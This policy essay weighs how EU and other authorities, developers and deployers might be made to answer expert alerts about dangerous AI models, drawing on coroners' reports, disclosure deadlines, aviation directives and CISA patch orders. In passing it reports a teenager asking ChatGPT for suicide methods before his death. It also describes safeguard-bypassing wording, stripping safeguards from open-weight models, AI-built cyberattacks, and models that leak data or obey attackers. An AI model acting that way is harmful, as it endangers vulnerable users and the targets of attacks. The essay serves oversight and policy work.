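A recipient that does not reply to a coroner faces no penalty. Coroners have no power to chase a missing reply or to ask for more detail after a vague one. They can tell the bereaved family by letter that the recipient has broken the law, copy that letter to the recipient, and pass a poor reply to a regulator. According to TLT, they also have no power to test a recipient's claim that it has already fixed the problem.

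The remaining way to get a developer to answer is embarrassment. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists the recipients that missed their deadline and is updated every six months. It is more reliable than a count of published replies, because coroners' offices first confirm that nothing has arrived. It is unknown whether the list makes anyone answer. A large AI company might mind being listed more than an ambulance service does, because a list of AI developers that had ignored an official warning would be much shorter than the coroners' list.

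The best-known report to technology companies followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online. In October 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the British government. Walker was concerned that the platforms did not separate children from adults or check users' ages, and that their algorithms supplied harmful material children had not asked for. He suggested that the government consider an independent regulator and the companies consider regulating themselves in the meantime.

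No British regulator then had general powers over such content, so a warning could reach companies that the state could not yet control. But a company could satisfy the duty by describing its safety features. Meta and Snap had launched parental supervision tools that year, and the coroner could not examine whether the tools worked. The Online Safety Act introduced binding rules in 2023 and lets the regulator Ofcom fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The bill was already before Parliament when Walker wrote, so his report can have been only one of several pressures.

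Coroners have begun to hear evidence about chatbots. An inquest in Winchester heard that, hours before he died, a 16-year-old boy had asked ChatGPT about ways to end his life, according to the news story *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way*. If a coroner in such a case believed that ChatGPT put other people at risk and that OpenAI should act, the coroner would have a duty to send OpenAI a report, just as they would with a hospital. It is unclear whether any AI company has received such a report.

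### Publication as the penalty

Security researchers put pressure on companies without any statute. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. The maker can use the time to write a fix, but if it does nothing, the finder publishes anyway.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made 90 days the best-known deadline. The team allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. When a maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before releasing the technical details, so that customers can install the update.

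The record is much better than the coroners'. By Project Zero's own count, makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) that it reported under the 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. These were mostly large companies dealing with a famous team, so a lone researcher might do worse. But in 2010, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found a similar effect in a broader set of flaws. Once a flaw became public, its maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

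Publication works here because it helps the people at risk. Customers learn that they should install an update, or stop using the product until there is one. Criminals may also learn about the flaw, but some of them may have known about it already, and they can't exploit it against anyone who installs the update.

Some weaknesses in AI models fit this pattern. If a researcher finds wording that bypasses a model's safeguards, the developer can block that wording, and on a hosted model the fix reaches every customer without an installation. A dangerous capability is harder to fix because the model learned it in training. The developer can restrict access to it with safeguards or retrain the model, but there may be no small fix that removes, for example, the ability to break into networks without harming the model's ordinary programming ability.

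Suppose the panel gave the hypothetical developer 90 days and then published its test logs. The 5,000 firms would learn that the model was dangerous, but criminals would learn which model to attack and perhaps how to remove its safeguards. If the developer had published the weights, criminals could use that knowledge for as long as copies survived. The developer would also know that no responsible panel would carry out such a threat, so the threat would put little pressure on it.

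The panel could publish less. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing the affected company, the product and the deadline date about a week after it reports a flaw, without technical details. A panel could do the same with an alert, and later announce if the developer has not answered. Even this would interest some attackers, so for the most dangerous capabilities the panel might have to name the developer but not the capability.

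### What developers owe outside experts now

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to giving developers a duty towards outside experts. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model with systemic risk before its release. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

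The code also includes rules taken from coordinated disclosure. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. This exception allows for the possibility that a finding about a model may be more dangerous to publish than an ordinary software flaw.

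It does not promise the evaluators an answer. If their findings show that a developer's risk assessment is materially wrong, the developer must update its model report to the AI Office, but it need not tell the evaluators whether it agreed with them. Who counts as an evaluator also matters. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

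California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, say to what extent outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can report such incidents to the same office, but the law gives them no right to a reply from the company.

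The law requires a large developer to provide a channel through which staff who work on these risks can report a serious danger anonymously, and to send them monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done. It doesn't require the developer to do either for an outside expert with the same evidence. A developer that can update an anonymous employee every month could presumably also respond to an alert from a majority of a 60-member official panel.

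New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't require them to answer outside experts' warnings either. Anthropic says that it and other companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could do so and still disregard them.

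A duty to reply would also require someone inside the company to be responsible for replying. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that signatories must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The owner of a risk, typically a senior manager in research or product development, can order changes to the model and would be the natural person to write the reply. But that manager may also have approved the release, so the staff responsible for assurance, such as internal auditors, should check the reply, and the board committee that oversees risk should see both the alert and the reply. Otherwise the communications department could answer the experts without any director knowing about the alert.

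### Anthropic and METR

A recent dispute shows how a developer behaves when it has invited criticism but has no legal duty to answer it. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to review parts of its risk reports, including one on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from causes such as more computing power. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in the assessment.

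The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

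In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, in which Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding to METR that it should have done so in the summer.

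It is also unclear whether METR caused the change. Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. On the other hand, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, so it must have seen them before they came out.

Anthropic gave a more direct answer only after a politician asked for one. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company on 27 November about METR's companion study of the acceleration. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with the study's conclusions (White 2026). White did not mention the threshold or the August report. An act-or-explain duty would have required Anthropic to say whether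 it accepted METR's finding about the July models and, if not, why.

In an earlier round, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

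Anthropic responded to criticism more fully than many recipients respond to coroners, but it had chosen its critic and agreed to the terms. A developer would have less reason to cooperate with a panel it had not chosen, and the duty would be meant for developers in that position.

### Suspicion and the right to be heard

Developers could object to having to answer a mere suspicion. Coroners' reports also start from a low threshold, since the investigation only has to give rise to "a concern" about future deaths. To compensate, the law requires little of the recipient, whose only obligation is to reply in writing, according to the Chief Coroner's manual.

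A coroner has investigated an actual death and must consider all the relevant evidence before writing, whereas the panel may never have seen the developer's internal tests, so it will make more mistakes. But a developer that has already run the right test can answer a mistaken alert quickly by describing the test and its result. If it has never run such a test, answering will take more work, but the experts had good reason to ask.

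A related complaint is that the panel could accuse a company without hearing it first. Article 41 of the EU Charter gives people the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. A request for an answer hardly counts as such a measure, and the developer can make its case in the answer. Similarly, under English law a coroner need not invite comments before sending a report, and a recipient that thinks the report is wrong can say so in its reply.

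The objection is stronger if the panel publishes the alert at once, because customers may leave before the developer has had time to answer. The panel could prevent this by publishing the alert and the reply together, or the alert alone if the developer has not replied by a fixed date. The panel can already withdraw its alerts, and there is no reason to copy the rule that a coroner cannot withdraw a report, even one that turns out to rest on a misunderstanding.

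### Trade secrets

A convincing reply might reveal how the developer trains its models or how to defeat its safeguards. Coroners face a milder version of this problem. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026) presumes that reports and replies will be public unless there is a compelling reason to restrict access. The Chief Coroner's office still removes details that could help someone cause a death, and recipients can argue against publication.

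AI companies may want to remove far more. METR disclosed in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. White told Byrne that the committee could not have it either, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it was worth accepting the redactions to get the report, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

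Still, METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Its terms had been worse in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. Under a statutory duty, the law would set these terms instead of the company. The developer could send its full reply to the AI Office and to panel members bound by confidentiality, and publish a version that marked any omissions.

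### Self-serving answers and lawsuits

Any company will describe its own model as favourably as it can. The public wording of Anthropic's August report left out a doubt that the company had recorded in private, though the wording was not false. If a developer's only duty were to reply to an alert, it could leave similar doubts out of its reply to the panel.

Developers can already face penalties for false answers, depending on who receives them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for misleading it, but not for misleading the panel. The fine would apply if the AI Office turned the panel's questions into a formal request for information.

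The AI Office can already demand answers from developers, so a separate duty on developers to answer the experts is unnecessary when the Office wants those answers. The duty would matter when the Office closed an alert or asked only easy questions.

Lawyers will reasonably worry that whatever the company writes could appear in a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must consider recalls and other safety interventions when deciding whether a product was defective. A developer that wrote "we have strengthened the safeguards" might therefore be helping a future claimant.

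Silence would not protect the developer much, however, because the alert shows that it knew of the suspected danger, and a judge may think worse of a developer that never looked into it. Existing law offers ways to limit the risk. In *Orkem v Commission* (Case 374/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company answer factual questions but cannot force it to admit that it broke the law. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Lawmakers could give similar protection to safety measures that a developer takes in response to an alert. They should not extend it to false statements, because developers could then mislead the panel without risk.

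## Should an alert bind the companies and agencies that use the model?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, only the organisations that run copies of the model can shut those copies down, so a duty on the regulator or the developer alone would leave them running.

Those organisations can be hard to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two Republican chairmen reported in November that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant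 handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. A developer in that position may not know who its users are, in which case it could not pass on a warning.

Companies and agencies may also not know which model they are using. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives in March. A firm that buys customer-service software could be using one of them without knowing it.

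The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the comparison as a warning that removing Chinese models would also take several years and cost billions. But in their foreword, the chairmen apply those figures to the earlier technologies and say that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Months seems more realistic for a single company, which can change its software without replacing any equipment. Finding every copy of the models across the economy could take much longer.

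The chairmen also want American companies to win this market, a goal unrelated to whether a particular model is dangerous. But copies of an open-weight model would be just as hard to trace whatever country it came from.

Their own examples include cases where a duty on users would not help. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip out the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An order to law-abiding companies would not stop criminals from doing so. In the same weeks, an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model broke into several large South Korean banks, and it made no difference whether the banks used DeepSeek themselves.

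It therefore makes sense to impose a duty on users when the danger is to those who run the model or to their customers, such as a hidden tendency to leak data or obey an attacker's instructions. If the danger comes from attackers, the warning has to reach their likely victims.

### Airworthiness directives

Aviation regulators have long given binding instructions to users. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part, and expects it to exist or develop in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive describes the problem and sets a deadline for an inspection, a repair or a restriction. Whoever operates the aircraft must comply, and each flight without the required work is a separate violation. An operator may propose another way of fixing the problem but needs the FAA's approval to use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency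 issues similar directives.

Such a notice can work quickly. In November 2025 Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on some A320-family aircraft, after a JetBlue flight suddenly lost altitude. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the computer before carrying passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and within three days Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work. Most airlines only had to restore an earlier version of the software. They also knew exactly which aircraft they had, whereas many users of an open-weight model could not say exactly what software they have.

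A binding notice achieves much less if its instructions are inadequate. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add pilot instructions to the flight manual but left the faulty flight-control software in place. In March 2019, the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157. The airlines could not have rewritten Boeing's software, just as most firms that use an AI model cannot retrain it.

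It is hard to measure how much the legal duty speeds up repairs, because every operator of an affected aircraft must comply. A US rule about software flaws allows a better comparison.

### Deadlines for fixing software

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix any software flaw on a new public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The order, *BOD 22-01*, normally gave agencies two weeks, or six months for flaws that had received their identification number before 2021. If an agency could not fix a flaw in time, it had to take the affected system off its network. CISA granted no waivers. Companies and state governments could use the list but did not have to.

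CISA listed a flaw only if it had an identification number and a clear remedy, and there was reliable evidence that attackers had used it. The panel's alert about the invented model would fail at least two of these tests. The experts only suspect that the model can break into networks, and there may be no remedy except to stop using it.

The results were encouraging at first. In 2023 CISA reported that listed flaws took an average of nine days less to fix than others, and 36 days less on systems connected to the internet. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, compared with 31% at state and local bodies and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to obey the directive. The difference suggests that the duty mattered, but the agencies also had to report their progress to CISA, which may have helped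 as much as the deadlines.

Listing a flaw may also speed up repairs by organisations that have no duty to act. The security company Bitsight studied organisations inside and outside the federal government and found that they fixed listed flaws 3.5 times as fast as others, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. But attackers were already using the listed flaws, so organisations had reason to hurry even without the listing. The median repair time for listed flaws was still 174 days, far longer than the two weeks that federal agencies normally had.

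Later figures are worse. Heaton's *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (2026) cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws last year and that the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Tenable, a security company, puts the share fixed the previous year at 38%. These data are not specific to federal agencies, so they do not show that the directive stopped working there. Verizon's medians also cannot be compared directly with Bitsight's, which come from a different set of organisations. But one weakness of the directive was that it required agencies to report on listed flaws without penalising those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

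In June 2026 CISA revoked the directive and replaced it with one that allows as little as three days for some flaws, as reported by Toulas (2026), in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*. The deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

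Agencies can postpone repairs of less dangerous flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack.

According to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, agencies have 180 days from 10 June to start meeting the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. CISA has already set even shorter deadlines for particular flaws. In October, it gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

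### Who issues the binding notice

In both systems, outsiders can supply the evidence, but a public authority decides whether to bind users. The NTSB can recommend an airworthiness directive after a crash, but only the FAA can issue it. CISA learns about attacks mainly from security companies, researchers and partner organisations. It discusses the evidence with those who report to it directly, then decides whether to add the flaw to the list.

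CISA does not fit the pattern neatly, because it is both an authority and an expert body with its own technical analysts. Experts may therefore bind users in some cases, as long as someone with legal power over those users takes responsibility for the order. Two systems cannot prove a general rule, but this one makes sense because a binding notice disrupts organisations that have done nothing wrong, and they need an authority they can challenge.

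The second step can be quick. CISA says it updates its list within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used a flaw. But an authority can also block a warning for years, as the FAA did in its long resistance to requiring ADS-B In. If only a regulator can bind users, its duty to answer experts matters more.

### Sending warnings to those who can defend against the danger

Two proposals choose whom to warn based on what they can do about the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the way security researchers privately warn software makers. Dual-use capabilities can serve both helpful and seriously harmful purposes, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) builds on the same approach and adds safety requirements inspired by bank regulation.

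| | Coordinated disclosure (2024) | Two-layer early warning system (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | AI developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers and government testers | Much the same groups, about models that developers use internally |
| Who sorts the reports | A coordinator, preferably inside the US government | A government coordinator in each country |
| Who receives them | Government agencies, AI companies and others able to help, such as cloud providers and DNA-synthesis companies | Expert groups for cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models |
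| What recipients must do | Analyse the report and respond, with no fixed measures or deadline | Follow plans agreed in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access; voluntary at first |
| What remains untested | The whole process, which two hypothetical scenarios illustrate | The whole system, including its three risk measures |

In one scenario in the 2024 proposal, a developer discovers during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the finding and informs the National Security Council, which advises the president. Government agencies then work with the developer to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and other systems. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

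O'Brien and colleagues say that plan can succeed only if attackers do not yet know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. They imagined defenders having a year's head start, but the House committees' account of Zhipu's model implies a gap of only about five months between Mythos and an open-weight model of similar ability. Once the weights are public and people know what the model can do, neither condition holds, and defenders can still repair their systems but without a head start.

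The proposal also places no strong duty on recipients. It recommends that each type of danger have a lead agency and that developers prepare response plans, but an agency could still receive a report and do too little. Mehta argues that much less work has gone into making sure somebody acts on a discovery than into making the discovery. The expert groups in the two-layer system would agree on their first measures before any report arrived. That would save time, although the agreed measures may not fit a new kind of danger.

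The second layer of Mehta's system would require more safeguards for riskier models. One measure estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of very capable models. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers with good access. If a fully independent tester spends 100 hours on a model but can use only its ordinary interface, those hours count as 20. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would lead to controls such as more audits or restrictions on the tools the model may use.

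These numbers look more precise than they are. Mehta describes the weights for access as placeholders and proposes to test the system through simulated emergencies. In the United States, the proposed coordinators are the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but neither has the power to demand such reports or enforce a response. The system also covers only models that developers use inside their own companies. Mehta sees released models as a natural second phase, so for now the proposal would not help the 5,000 firms in the invented case.

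Still, both proposals suggest that it is better to choose recipients by who needs the warning to protect themselves than by who uses the model. If the panel is right that the invented model can break into networks, a hospital that has never used it may need the warning more than a marketing agency that uses it every day. The hospital could repair its exposed systems first and watch for attacks.

### Thousands of recipients

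A regulator would not need to read 5,000 explanations of why firms had or had not followed an alert, and it could not do so anyway. Airlines and federal agencies do the work each notice requires and keep records, but they don't have to write a long explanation each time. The agencies also send CISA much of their information automatically.

The harder problem is finding the companies and agencies that use a model. Aircraft have registration numbers, and federal agencies must track their systems, including those that suppliers host for them. AI models have no comparable register. The House committees want companies to have an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Firms could then search their own software when a notice arrived. Without such lists, a duty to act would mostly affect firms that had been honest about which models they used.

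Contracts can extend a notice's requirements to suppliers. CISA's new directive does not apply to federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that run or support their systems, according to the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, has made matching rules mandatory by 7 December. A large deployer could similarly require its software suppliers to disclose their models and to replace a model after an official notice about it.

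### How much users need to understand

Most deployers could not test whether a model can break into networks, so they would have no basis for disputing the experts' suspicion. An act-or-explain duty would therefore make little sense for them.

Companies and agencies that use a model do not need to judge the danger if the regulator gives them a definite instruction. An airline can inspect a part without repeating the analysis that showed why it might fail. A deployer does know what would happen if it stopped using the model, so the regulator could reasonably require an explanation only when the deployer wants an exception or more time.

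Even large organisations need help with technical judgements. CISA says it publishes the answers to three of its four questions for every numbered flaw. Garrity, whose company sells this kind of data, puts the coverage at 45.8%. If he is right, agencies must assess more than half of the flaws themselves. A small firm that received a vague warning about an AI model would be much worse off.

### Harm from stopping suddenly

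In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type until airlines had inspected them, and Alaska and United cancelled hundreds of flights. The cancellations were justified to avoid another accident. But stopping an AI system can itself endanger people, if a hospital uses it to sort urgent cases or a bank uses it to detect fraud. If thousands of firms switched to the same replacement at once, they might overload its servers.

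The issuer of a notice can ask for less than complete withdrawal of the model. A firm could cut the model off from its internal network, have staff check its decisions, or start by no longer using it for new cases. CISA accepts isolating a system as a way of taking it off the network. It also removes a flaw from its list if the official repair causes a bigger problem than the flaw, and restores the entry once the maker fixes the repair. An AI regulator could use the same test and withdraw an instruction that was doing more harm than the model.

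Deployers that provide essential services should plan how they would replace a model before any alert arrives. If replacing it takes months, an order to remove it within two weeks will either interrupt those services dangerously or be widely disobeyed.

### Leaks

A warning to 5,000 firms would not stay secret for long. CISA can publish its list of software flaws because attackers are already exploiting every one of them and each has a known remedy. An alert about a model may describe a problem that attackers are not yet exploiting and that has no known remedy.

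O'Brien and colleagues would at first alert only those who need to know. Companies worry that even those recipients will leak trade secrets, so the coordinator would need strong security. Once there is something useful for ordinary deployers to do, the regulator can tell them without disclosing the evidence. An instruction such as "Remove this model's access to your internal network by Friday" helps an attacker less than a record of how the model broke into a network. The instruction still reveals which model worries the authorities, so the regulator would have to decide whether enough users could protect themselves to justify revealing it.

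### What the AI Act asks of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act already requires deployers to stop using a dangerous system, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

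These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

Even then, an alert about a general-purpose model would not automatically oblige anyone to stop using it. Of the 5,000 firms in the invented case, most of those that use the model to write advertisements or code would fall outside Article 26. A firm that uses it to rank job applicants would be covered, but the suspected danger arises when someone removes the safeguards, which ranking applicants as instructed does not involve. An alert that the model leaked applicants' personal data would be different, because that danger would come from normal use. The firm would still have to hear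 about the alert, and the Act does not require the AI Office to tell deployers.

The Commission cannot fill this gap through Article 93, which lets it request measures only from developers. But under Article 79, national market surveillance authorities can require an "operator", a term that includes deployers, to take corrective action if an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules. So an alert could eventually lead to an order to stop using a particular system, but the authority would first have to evaluate that system. For a model used in thousands of products, it would have to repeat the evaluation many times.

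## What would a duty to respond have to contain?

Only the Commission can compel a developer, and only a public authority can order thousands of firms to stop using a model. A workable duty therefore starts by requiring the AI Office to answer the alert, and the developer and its customers have to do only what the authorities then decide. But a rule that requires only that the AI Office "shall respond" would let it answer vaguely and would not settle what happens if it doesn't answer.

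### What the alert must state

Article 90(3), as published by the European Commission, does not require an alert to state how confident the panel is or what it wants done, but the words "at least" leave room to require both.

The evidence should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. For the invented model, that means saying which version the experts tested, how they removed the safeguards, and how often the model's attempts to break in succeeded and failed.

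Confidence is harder to express. The ESRB regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, provides for a colour code that shows the level of a risk. The AI Office could not tell from a single colour whether a danger is likely but modest or unlikely but disastrous, and those call for different responses. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in 2009 that readers of sentences from UN climate reports interpreted words such as "likely" as much closer to even odds than the scientists intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. The panel could give its members' median estimate and the range, for example "10%, with estimates from 2% to 40%". The range would show the AI Office how far the experts disagree.

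The panel should have the option of proposing an action, but should vote on it separately so that disagreement about the remedy does not delay the warning. The panel should also say what evidence would change its mind, so that the AI Office knows which test to run.

### Who answers, and how soon

One named official should sign the answer, most obviously the director of the AI Office. Otherwise an alert may be closed without any one person being responsible for the decision.

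Existing deadlines for answering experts differ enormously. The last column applies each of them to an alert sent on 1 March 2027.

| Who must answer | Time allowed or taken | What is due | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, to the scientific panel | 14 days from a complete alert | Decision whether to launch a measure | 15 March 2027 |
| Recipient of a coroner's report | 56 days | Written reply | 26 April 2027 |
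| US Secretary of Transportation, to the NTSB | 90 days | Written reply | 30 May 2027 |
| Commission, to the ESRB on stablecoins | About 14 weeks | Report on action or inaction | 7 June 2027 |
| European agencies, to the ESRB on cyber incidents | About 43 months | Final report on one part | October 2030 |

Leading developers replace their models before most of these deadlines would expire. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. At that pace, a reply after 56 days would arrive at about the same time as the next model, and a reply after 90 days would probably describe a model that the developer no longer considered its best. If attackers can get an open-weight model that matches a restricted one after about five months, a 90-day wait also uses up more than half of the time that defenders have.

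An alert about one version of a model still matters after the developer releases the next. Firms often keep the old version in their products, and the new one may have the same capability. An alert should therefore cover later versions unless the developer shows that they behave differently.

Two weeks is enough for a first answer but not for most tests, so it makes sense to set a separate deadline for each. Similarly, the parts of an ESRB recommendation typically have their own reporting and implementation deadlines, according to Banka Slovenije's *Macroprudential oversight in the EU*.

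The AI Office also needs to be able to ask the panel for missing evidence. Under the current rules, each request restarts the two-week period. A better rule would pause the period only once, for at most a week.

### Interim steps

The AI Office can act before it knows whether the panel is right. It can send the alert to the developer, without details that would help an attacker, and ask it to keep the tested version of the model and the relevant logs. If the developer deletes them, it may be impossible to find out later whether the panel was right. The Office can also warn the cybersecurity agencies that would have to defend likely targets.

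Restricting the model at this stage is legally awkward because nobody has evaluated it yet. But Article 93, in the European Commission's current text, lets the AI Office start a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting anything. A developer with doubts about its own model may agree to hold back a feature for a few weeks, especially if nobody announces the delay.

### What counts as a reply

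The rule should accept "we are reviewing this" only under certain conditions. It is sometimes the honest answer, but the FAA's answers after the Washington collision show why it should not be enough by itself.

| Answer | What it must include |
|---|---|
| Accept | What the AI Office will do, and by when |
| Accept in part | Which findings it accepts, with reasons for rejecting the others |
| Refuse | Evidence against the panel's main findings, or a legal or practical reason for not acting |
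| Cannot tell yet | The test that will settle the question, and the date of the result |

A practical reason could be that a more dangerous model needs the evaluators first.

### Who judges the reply

The panel understands the evidence best, but it would be judging the reply to its own alert. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, is more detached but may lack the technical knowledge. The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU bodies and could look into a failure to reply, but is not equipped to decide whether a model can break into networks.

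ESRB members tend to give one another high grades. ESRB's *Compliance report* (2021) rated every addressee fully compliant with a recommendation on monitoring debt moratoria (pauses in loan repayments). ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025) found the addressees largely compliant with part of the cyber recommendation. Whatever the reason for the high grades, a grade would be of little use to the AI Office, which would learn more from a specific comment such as "You have not explained the third test log."

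The panel should therefore be able to object once, by naming the evidence that the answer leaves out, and the AI Office should have to reply to that point. If the second reply is no better, the panel could tell the Board. The AI Office would still make the decision.

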